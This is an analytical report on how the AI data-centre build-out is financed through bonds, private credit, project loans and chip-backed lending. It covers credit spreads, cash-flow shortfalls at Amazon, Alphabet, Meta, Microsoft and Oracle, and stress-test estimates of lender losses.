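The five hyperscalers sold $93 billion of bonds in the US in 2025, up from less than $17 billion in 2024, by Atkins' count. Their share of all new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market*. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans worldwide by late July, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. More than half of the $489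 billion came from borrowers other than the five hyperscalers.

### The discount on a new bond

A company that sells a large new bond usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than on its existing bonds to attract enough buyers. Investors call the difference the new-issue concession. The concession is a useful early sign of strain, because a borrower that can't find enough buyers has to raise it straight away.

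At the start of October, Microsoft's 2057 bonds, sold in 2017, paid about 59 basis points over Treasuries. By the week of its new bond sale, they paid 74, and the new 30-year bond paid 95. Investors lending to Microsoft for 30 years could therefore get roughly 36 basis points more than four weeks earlier. The older bonds' spread had risen by 15 basis points before the sale, and the other 21 are the gap between the new bond and the older ones.

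The true concession was probably smaller than 21. The old bond pays only 4.5 percent interest, so it trades at around $78 for each $100 that Microsoft owes. In a default, its owner could claim the same $100 as the new bond's owner, despite having paid much less. That extra protection justifies a lower spread on the old bond even without a concession on the new one.

Demand for the new bonds was strong. Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer, according to Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*. That figure overstates demand, though, because fund managers who expect to get only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. InternetUA reports that the banks first offered the 40-year bond at about 135 basis points over Treasuries, in line with similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon. Those companies have lower ratings, so at that starting price Microsoft was getting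 little benefit from its AAA rating.

A higher concession will do little to slow the borrowing. Paying 21 basis points more than necessary on all $25 billion would have cost Microsoft $53 million a year, compared with planned capital spending of about $170 billion. John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, asks in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* whether a borrower that expects returns of 30 to 50 percent from AI cares about another 50 or 100 basis points. If it doesn't, a lender has little reason to hurry, because the next bond may well be cheaper. Brill says Invesco is keeping money back for this reason. But if enough buyers wait, concessions rise and existing bonds fall in price.

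### Higher default risk or too many bonds

A spread can rise because the borrower has become more likely to default or because investors already own as many of its bonds as they want. In the first case, the extra income only makes up for extra losses, while in the second, the lender gets paid more for the same risk.

Supply was probably not the main cause, because the companies that sold the most bonds weren't hit hardest. Amazon sold four times as many bonds as Oracle or Meta, yet InternetUA reports that CDS prices rose noticeably for the companies with weaker ratings, and names Oracle and Meta. Oracle's CDS price also nearly doubled between July and December, even though its only dollar bond sale of the year was in February. The five hyperscalers had sold $132 billion by the end of July and $182 billion by the end of October. Half of the increase was a single sale by Microsoft, so the other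 four were borrowing much less in those months than before. Investors may have been reacting to bonds they expected Oracle to sell later, but that would mean they were worried about its need for cash, which is also a reason to fear default.

Oracle's worst days also followed news about AI revenue. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which renewed doubts about what American AI spending would earn. Days later, on 20 July, the spread on Oracle's bonds due in 2056 rose 8 basis points to 263. At a duration of about 12, that widening meant a loss of around 1 percent in a day.

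Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, offered another test in September. Banks sell more bonds than any other industry, but their CDS prices had stayed steady while the hyperscalers' rose. Slok concluded that investors were repricing the hyperscalers' "credit fundamentals". The comparison rules out a market-wide problem, such as dealers running short of capacity to hold bonds. It is weaker evidence against a glut of hyperscaler debt, because many funds limit how much they hold of any one company, and a fund that has reached its limit on Amazon can still buy a bank's bonds.

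Supply also appears to affect what bonds pay. MUFG found in July that technology bonds paid more than the investment-grade average in dollars but less in sterling, where they paid 87 basis points against 95 for the index. A company's chance of default is the same in every currency, so the difference suggests that dollar investors had more of this debt to absorb. However, the sterling index contains few technology bonds, and they may come from safer companies.

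Microsoft itself is the best case for supply. Its old bonds lost about 2 percent in October, when its ratings were stable and it still expected positive free cash flow for the year to June 2027. Hedging probably played a part too. MUFG mentions heavy hedging as one reason for the wider dollar spreads, and Microsoft's five-year CDS cost 54 basis points in the week that its five-year bond paid 45. An investor who bought both would have earned less than a Treasury pays. Few people would buy that insurance out of fear that Microsoft will default within five years, but someone with a large exposure to AI might buy it as protection against a general fall. (Traders often measure bond spreads against swap rates instead of Treasury yields, which can change a 9-point gap.)

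Oracle's spread therefore rose mostly because of default risk, and Microsoft's mostly because of supply and hedging. Meta is harder to classify. In October it reported its first cash burn in more than a decade, which is a good reason for investors to charge it more. But investors also had to buy more Meta-related debt than the $25 billion of bonds it sold, because the debt of Hyperion and El Paso also depends on rent from Meta.

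### Calm in the rest of the market

Brill puts the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. That is low by historical standards, and it means lenders were charging an ordinary company with a middling investment-grade rating only a little more than they charged Microsoft. Queen describes a "tale of two markets" in which some AI companies' bonds rated AA or A trade at spreads normal for BBB or BB, while spreads on most other companies' bonds are unusually tight.

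Microsoft's bond sales show how far the big technology companies have slipped relative to other investment-grade borrowers. In January 2017 Microsoft sold a ten-year bond at a spread of 85 basis points, about 35 below the investment-grade average of around 120. In October 2026 it paid a lower spread, 65 basis points, but that was only about 13 below the average.

The market's calm is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because many buyers care more about the total yield than the spread, and investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their ten-year range. An insurer that needs a 5 percent yield to meet its obligations can get it from a safe company without thinking much about whether a spread of 78 basis points is enough for the credit risk. If Treasury yields fell, some of those buyers would leave, and spreads could rise even if no company's finances changed.

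There are reasonable arguments that the hyperscalers' bonds are good value. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks credit concerns may be overblown, because much of the debt comes from companies with low leverage and rising earnings. Brill of Invesco calculates that the hyperscalers have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of yearly EBITDA since the end of 2024. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of EBITDA, which would be comfortable for almost any company. However, Oracle is weaker than the group figure suggests, and Invesco and J.P. Morgan both do business in these bonds.

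### Effects on other borrowers

Hyperscalers' bonds compete with other borrowers' bonds for investors' money. Economists at the European Central Bank wrote in August that the euro bond market was adapting well to the new borrowers, but that they might make it harder for other companies to raise money and could also raise governments' borrowing costs. Viktor Hjort, head of credit strategy at the bank BNP Paribas, calls the result a "bond glut", as 冯迪凡 (2026) reports in *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险？*. Kevin Thozet of the French fund manager Carmignac argues in Analist.nl's *Hyperscalers beconcurreren Amerikaanse overheid op obligatiemarkt* that the hyperscalers now compete with the US government for the same long-term capital.

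AI borrowing could raise other companies' borrowing costs even if spreads stay low. If it pushes up Treasury and corporate yields by the same amount, the spread doesn't change, but a supermarket chain still pays more for a loan. The effect would show up in government yields, where it is much harder to isolate. Adam Slater of Oxford Economics estimates that each percentage point on the ten-year Treasury yield lowers US output by 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Assuming AI caused a third of the rise in yields since February, he estimates that it could have lowered output by 0.1 percent. For a rise of about one point, a third would lower output by 0.03 to 0.1 percent, so his figure is at the top of that range.

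The evidence from Europe is weaker. French ten-year yields rose from about 3.7 percent to nearly 5 percent in six months, but France has a budget deficit above 5 percent of GDP and would probably have faced higher rates anyway. Goldman Sachs found that large European companies' interest costs have risen by half as a share of sales since 2022 and have cut profits by more than 5 percent, but most of the hyperscalers' euro bonds are far too recent to have caused that.

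Brill points out that the spending also supports banks, utilities and industrial companies, and that nobody really knows how strong their credit would look without it. A bond fund that sells Meta and buys a power company to reduce its AI risk may have reduced it less than its managers think.

### Whether bondholders are paid enough

Even Oracle's troubles have been bearable for a diversified fund. Its $117 billion of bonds are a little over 1 percent of an investment-grade market of roughly $10 trillion. If those bonds have a duration of 8 and their spreads rose as much as the CDS price did between July and December, they lost around 14 percent. A fund that copies the index would have lost less than 0.2 percent, or under a quarter of the extra income it earns over Treasuries in a year. A repricing of the whole sector would cause a larger loss. If AI and data-centre bonds make up 14.5 percent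 of the fund and their spreads rise by 50 basis points, the fund loses about 0.6 percent, or three-quarters of a year's extra income.

A rise in credit spreads affects pension funds and insurers differently depending on how they value their promises. Dutch pension funds have traditionally used a risk-free interest rate, so when spreads rise, their bonds lose value but their promises to pensioners don't, which is why Geeroms' warning to them makes sense. American company pension plans discount their promises at the yields of highly rated corporate bonds, so a rise in those spreads reduces the value of both their bonds and their promises. US life insurers carry most investment-grade bonds at cost in their regulatory accounts, so a fall in price hardly affects their capital unless the bonds are then downgraded.

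None of these accounting rules fixes the problem of concentration. An insurer can own Meta's bonds, part of Hyperion's debt and a stake in a private credit fund that lends to Meta's landlords, and a different department may manage each holding under its own limit. Some investors have responded by asking for better terms instead of wider spreads. Brill reports that they now want faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings rather than construction sites. For a lender to a special-purpose vehicle, those protections can easily be worth more than another 20 basis points.

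Allianz concluded in September that spreads "do not fully compensate" lenders. The warning about falling bond prices has since proved right for Oracle, and lenders now get much more for taking its risk. Allianz's conclusion is therefore less true of Oracle than it was. Companies rated B, well below investment grade, have defaulted at about 3 percent a year over the past few decades, while a seller of Oracle CDS at 385 basis points breaks even at a default rate of 6.4 percent a year. That would be generous pay for the risk of an ordinary weak company, but Oracle's risk depends unusually heavily on whether OpenAI can pay its bills, and the history of B-rated companies is little help in judging that.

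Allianz's case is now strongest for the long bonds of the safest companies. An insurer that holds Microsoft's ten-year bond until 2036 earns many times what the risk of default would justify. But a fund that may have to sell the 30-year bond next year is poorly paid for its risk. A 7-basis-point rise in the spread would cancel the fund's extra income for the year, and the spread on Microsoft's older long bonds rose by twice that in October.

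## Judging whether debt markets can keep financing the build-out

A lender who is happy with today's spread still has to ask how much more the company will borrow. The yearly amount comes from a short sum:

Operating cash flow − capital spending − payments to shareholders = surplus or shortfall

The table works through the sum for Amazon and Meta.

| | Amazon, year to September 2026 | Meta, 2026 (estimate) |
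|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $168.3 billion | $135 billion |
| Capital spending | $210.7 billion | $140 billion |
| Free cash flow | -$42.4 billion | -$5 billion |
| Dividends | None | About $5 billion |
| Shortfall | $42.4 billion | About $10 billion |

Amazon's cash flows come from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), and its capital spending is calculated as the difference between them. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the shortfall, so it has probably already borrowed some of the money it will need next year.

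Meta's column is a rougher estimate. Its operations brought in $96.9 billion in the first nine months, according to the Chinese news report *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). In the third quarter, about 51 cents of each dollar of revenue became operating cash, and the estimate assumes the same rate in the fourth. It also assumes that fourth-quarter revenue and capital spending fall in the middle of Meta's forecast ranges, and it leaves out share buybacks. Meta's $9.9 billion legal settlement could make the result worse, depending on when Meta pays it.

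### Free cash flow and spending plans

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX*. Three of the four had negative free cash flow, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
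|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | -$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | -$9.1 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | -$2.1 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | About $170 billion |

Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter, but outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, so some of that spending will fall in later quarters instead. Alphabet's cash flow will probably get worse, because the company has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its plan for the year. Even if its operations bring in $5.2 billion more than in the third quarter, when it paid a European Union fine of that amount, free cash flow will be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion.

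Over the year to September, the four companies still had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta pay roughly $40 billion of that in dividends. If the next three quarters are like the third, the yearly total will be about minus $104 billion before dividends. The Chinese financial site CFi reports that the four companies' cash capital spending rose 108 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter, while operating cash flow rose only 10.4 percent.

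Oracle is in a weaker position, with the cash deficit of nearly $42 billion that S&P forecasts for the year to May 2027.

The companies have given few figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion. Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta put off giving guidance, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, about 37 percent more than in 2026.

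These companies are becoming less able to stop building whenever they like, although that freedom is the usual reassurance. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, up from $707 billion three months earlier. The September figure equals more than four and a half years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Meta has $121.4 billion of non-cancelable contracts due in 2027, although some of them pay for cloud capacity and count as running costs. A company can delay projects it has not yet signed for, but it has to pay for the signed ones even in a bad year.

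The companies can also draw on savings or sell shares. Phillips notes that Meta holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover this year's estimated shortfall eight times. Meta will also create a new class of non-voting stock in January 2027, partly to pay for future investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). But shareholders are getting less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent on the day after its results, and a fall like that reduces how much a company can raise by selling new shares.

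### Invesco's forecast

Invesco's Brill makes the best-developed optimistic case. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. On that path, borrowing needs could begin to fall in 2028. Brill is also reassured that yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion since the end of 2024, which "nearly matched" the $365 billion of new debt. Invesco's portfolios may hold these companies' bonds.

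The match between debt and EBITDA means little, because debt is the amount owed on a particular day, while EBITDA is earned over a year. The ratio still looks comfortable, but EBITDA leaves out capital spending, which now absorbs nearly all the cash, and the $365 billion of debt excludes leases that have not yet begun.

Much more depends on Brill's assumption that EBITDA will grow 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, reaching 2.2 times its 2026 level. The table below tests this with a simple model of the five hyperscalers. It starts from operating cash flow of $725 billion in 2026, a Goldman Sachs estimate from November 2025 that appears in Allianz Global Investors' *AI disruption*, and assumes that this grows at the same rate as EBITDA. Capital spending is set at $1,142 billion in 2027, to reproduce Brill's figure of minus $200 billion for free cash flow, and grows 10 percent a year after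 that.

| Yearly growth in operating cash flow | Free cash flow in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | -$200 billion | -$31 billion | +$211 billion | -$20 billion |
| 20 percent | -$272 billion | -$212 billion | -$129 billion | -$613 billion |
| 10 percent | -$344 billion | -$379 billion | -$417 billion | -$1,140 billion |

At 30 percent growth, the model follows the same pattern as Brill's forecast, and the companies need to borrow very little over the three years combined. At 20 percent, which would be excellent for almost any business, free cash flow is still negative in 2029 and the companies need to borrow more than $600 billion. The last row uses roughly the third quarter's growth rate. The companies would surely cut spending before they borrowed $1.1 trillion, so the row shows how soon they would have to slow the build-out.

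The third quarter may understate the trend, because a data centre uses cash for a year or more before customers start to pay. Cloud sales grew 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google, and the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost describes capacity as sold out, with orders running to 2028. Still, operating cash flow growth has to triple to reach Brill's rate.

Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete is gloomier. He forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). If the period includes 2026, the $1.8 trillion is too low, because this year's plans and Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 would leave little for 2028. If it covers only 2027 and 2028, the shortfall averages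 $300 billion a year, considerably worse than Brill's.

Bond investors could probably supply $600 billion over three years. At 6 percent, interest would be about $37 billion a year, or 3 percent of the operating cash flow in the middle row for 2029. Concentration is the harder limit. If the companies raised it all from investment-grade bonds and the rest of the market stayed the same size, AI and data-centre firms would go from 14.5 percent of the market to more than 19 percent. Many funds would reach their limits on individual companies well before that.

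Allianz Global Investors argued that the market could absorb the borrowing because investors would have to reinvest about $1 trillion from older bonds maturing in 2026 and another $500 billion in interest. The interest is a real source of demand, but the maturing bonds are a weaker one because most companies sell new bonds to replace them, taking back the money they have just repaid. The fund manager also expected little change in net new bonds, but Brill cites figures showing that US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds by the end of August, 29.8 percent more than a year earlier.

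### Lenders other than bondholders

Bonds issued by the hyperscalers themselves make up only about half of AI lending. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches there, divides the rest by what the lender relies on for repayment.

| Kind of lending | Amount | What repays the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | About $520 billion | The whole company |
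| Project and data-centre loans | About $250 billion | Rent from the tenants of particular buildings |
| Private credit | About $200 billion (Hepp's estimate) | Varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion | A pool of rents or other contracts |
| Loans secured on chips | About $35 billion | Fees for computing capacity, or the sale of the chips |

Banks lend mostly to projects. They usually rank ahead of other lenders, and their loans mature much sooner than a hyperscaler's bonds, so the borrower has to refinance within a few years. Traditional insurers and pension funds tend to buy the safer, rated part of a deal. Private credit funds and insurers owned by private equity firms take more of the junior debt, which loses money first. EnterpriseAM's *How off-balance-sheet financing is masking the true cost of the AI boom* cites a UBS estimate that technology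 companies had drawn $450 billion from private funds by early 2025, more than twice Hepp's figure for private credit. UBS probably counted technology companies with little connection to AI, and the gap shows how hard this market is to measure.

A chip-backed loan works like a car loan, in that the lender can take the chips and sell them if the borrower stops paying. The loan therefore has to shrink at least as fast as the chips lose value. Suppose a lender puts up $80 towards $100 of chips, to be repaid in equal parts over five years. After two years the borrower owes $48. The lender is safe if the chips lose 25 percent of their value each year, because they are still worth $56. At 40 percent a year they are worth only $36, which leaves the lender $12 short. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, but Hepp notes that faster chips arrive every two or three, and if several borrowers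 failed at once, many used chips would come onto the market together.

Some deals add a guarantor. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion and buy chips for the AI developer Anthropic, which leases them. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. Because of that promise, the senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays on its debt. But Broadcom's business depends on selling AI chips, so it would have the least money when it had to pay. Hepp compares the promise to the bond insurance that failed to protect lenders in 2008.

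The cloud company CoreWeave got about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, and one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Schmedders. For those two years, the lender is relying on customers who have not signed yet. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity until 2032 reduces this risk, but it is the same sort of guarantee as Broadcom's.

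### How losses could spread

The BIS bulletin that Eren published in October examines how vehicles turn hyperscalers' leases into rated debt and where the losses would fall. According to Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*, its main warning is that the risk ends up with a handful of companies. An insurer that owns the debt of ten vehicles appears to have ten borrowers, but it depends on only two companies if Meta and Oracle rent all ten buildings. The BIS has put lending to AI firms at 8 percent of all private credit, which is consistent with Hepp's $200 billion if private credit totals about $2.5 trillion.

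Schmedders adds that losses can spread without a default. If Meta only cut its spending plans, investors might mark down the bonds of its financing vehicles, its suppliers' shares and the loans to its landlords in the same week. Lenders would then hesitate to refinance otherwise sound projects. Pimco's funds have already reduced this kind of exposure. By late October they had sold about half of the $10 billion they lent to an Oracle data centre in April, as they had with Hyperion.

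Hepp's stress test estimates the credit losses from a severe repricing that takes $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares. Loans secured on shares react fastest, because the borrower must post more collateral when the shares fall. Asset-backed lending reacts when someone revalues the collateral. Project loans get into trouble when the tenant's credit weakens or the loan matures and no one will refinance it. Bonds of strong companies mostly just fall in price. The test estimates permanent credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, so the $140 billion that leads Hepp's summary is the top of the range.

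That is between 6 and 13 percent of the lending in the table. But if the hyperscalers keep paying their own bonds, the whole loss would fall on the other $545 billion and amount to 11 to 26 percent of it. Hepp expects private credit funds and specialised AI vehicles to take most of the loss, which would pass through to the pension plans and endowments that invest in those funds. Banks would lose relatively little.

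The size of the share-price fall is an assumption rather than a forecast, and losses could be bigger than the test shows because Hepp excludes leases that have not yet started and could not measure suppliers' guarantees. The lending has also grown quickly. The estimate of this year's new debt in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) is more than half of everything in Hepp's table. If lending doubled and the loss rates stayed the same, the top of the loss range would be $280 billion.

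Recent events support one part of the analysis. According to Schmedders, companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November. That loss is 30 to 42 percent of the fall in Hepp's test. The main effect on credit so far has been wider spreads.

The BIS sounds much more worried than Hepp, but their views are closer than they look. In June it warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). That comparison is hard to defend on losses alone, since the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks worldwide lost about $2.2 trillion in that crisis, roughly 16 times Hepp's worst case. But the BIS is concerned about disruption, and lenders can stop lending because they don't know who holds the bad loans, even if few loans are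 bad. One of its worries is that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

The European Central Bank has simulated a severe shock to private credit, the Financial Times reports in *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. In the simulation, direct losses at eurozone institutions were limited, but the wider effects were larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds.

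### Dependence on OpenAI

By late 2025 OpenAI had committed to more than $1.4 trillion of long-term computing contracts, according to EnterpriseAM. The same report cites a Financial Times count of $120 billion in data-centre financing that technology companies had moved into special-purpose vehicles, about two-thirds of it for Oracle. Much of the debt that appears to depend on Oracle, or on a data centre in Michigan or Texas, therefore depends partly on OpenAI's ability to pay.

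OpenAI's half of Oracle's contracted revenue is roughly $320 billion. If OpenAI pays that evenly over five years, the longest term Oracle's customers sign for, Oracle receives $64 billion a year. If OpenAI paid 20 percent less, Oracle would lose about $13 billion a year. Most data centre costs are fixed, so nearly all of that would come off Oracle's EBITDA of about $30 billion. Oracle's EBITDA will be higher by the time the full payments begin, but its debt will be higher too.

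OpenAI missed its revenue goal in the fourth quarter, but it can still make its payments to Oracle with its investors' money. Oracle then pays a landlord, and the landlord pays a bank or a private credit fund. Even a lender that has studied the building and the lease carefully may therefore be relying on OpenAI's next fundraising.

Some of those investors are also OpenAI's suppliers. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of the investments between AI firms, 46.4 percent by value also involved a supplier and its customer. Firms have ordinary reasons to make these deals, such as securing scarce chips, and a supplier often knows the customer's business better than a bank does. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its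 investment, so lenders can't count on it for a rescue.

How badly an OpenAI failure would hurt Oracle depends on the cause. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic or Google, Oracle could rent them the same data centers, perhaps at a good price while capacity is scarce. If OpenAI failed because people would not pay enough for AI, Oracle would be looking for tenants at the same time as other data center owners.

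### How dearer credit would slow construction

Separate vehicles are more sensitive to interest rates than the hyperscalers, because they borrow most of the cost and have little cash to spare. If a developer built a copy of Hyperion today and had to pay one percentage point more on $27 billion of debt, interest would rise by $270 million a year, and the cash available for each $1 due would fall from Hyperion's $1.12 to about $1.02. To restore the margin, the developer would have to raise the rent by about 10 percent or borrow less.

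A loan's terms can matter far more than its price, and the cost of the faster repayment Brill describes is easy to underestimate. The figures below are for each $100 million borrowed and repaid in equal yearly amounts.

| Loan | Yearly payment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 6.5 percent | $9.1 million | |
| 20 years at 7.5 percent | $9.8 million | +8 percent |
| 10 years at 6.5 percent | $13.9 million | +53 percent |

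A project that could easily bear the extra percentage point might not be viable with the shorter loan, because few tenants would agree to pay 50% more rent. Stronger lease protections also shift risk to the technology company. If lenders insist that it cannot leave after four years, it loses the flexibility it wanted and has to put more of the lease on its balance sheet from the day the building opens.

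Lenders' preference for finished sites creates another problem, because someone has to pay for construction first. A large developer can use its own money or a bank loan for two years, but a small one can't, so its site is left with a power connection and no building. If credit tightened, developers without a signed tenant would probably lose access first, followed by specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave and then by companies near the bottom of investment grade, like Oracle. Alphabet and Microsoft would still be able to borrow long after the others had stopped.

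Even so, trouble at small developers would affect the big companies. Microsoft's late deliveries in the third quarter show how much it relies on other firms to build for it. If those firms could not borrow, Microsoft would have to wait for the capacity or finance the buildings itself. Financing them itself would keep construction going but move debt from the vehicles to Microsoft's own accounts, where rating agencies count it in full.

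### Who bears the loss in three cases

The model's three growth rates correspond roughly to AI revenue arriving as Brill expects, arriving some years late, or falling well short.

| | Revenue arrives | Revenue arrives late | Revenue falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Keep nearly all the gain | Lower share prices, and new shares that dilute them | Most of the loss |
| Lenders to the strongest companies | Full repayment | Full repayment, but lower bond prices for years | Very probably full repayment, after a large fall in prices |
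| Lenders to Oracle | Full repayment and higher bond prices | A probable fall to junk | A serious risk of default |
| Private credit funds and junior lenders to vehicles | Full repayment | Losses where a loan matures before the revenue comes | Permanent losses on many deals |

If revenue arrives, the main risk to lenders is the heavy supply of new bonds until about 2028. Investors who bought Oracle's debt at a wide spread would do very well. Some chip-backed loans could still go bad, because strong demand encourages the development of faster chips that make the old ones obsolete.

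The late case is the most awkward for debt markets. The hyperscalers would need around $600 billion over three years and would have good reason to keep building because customers would eventually come. But some project loans may come due before those customers arrive. A vehicle whose five-year loan matures in 2030 has to refinance on the evidence available that year. The fibre-optic networks of the 1990s became indispensable, but Chicago Booth notes that many of the companies that first financed them did not survive. Hepp expects such losses to come slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations. A pension fund might not learn for a year or two that it had lost money.

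Gartner's forecast is closer to the third case. According to Schmedders, Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Owners would bear most of such a shortfall through poor returns before lenders lost anything. The wider economy would suffer too. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS compares the boom with earlier ones that ended in falling investment and a recession.

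In this case, the hyperscalers' own bondholders would be better protected than the size of the failure suggests, as long as the companies cut spending early. Operating cash flow in 2028 is $877 billion in the model's last row. If the companies halved capital spending from its 2027 level to $571 billion, free cash flow would rise from minus $344 billion to plus $306 billion in a year. The same cut would take $571 billion of yearly sales from chipmakers, builders and power suppliers, and leave the weaker landlords with half-finished sites. How fast the companies could cut depends on how many purchase commitments their suppliers would let them cancel.
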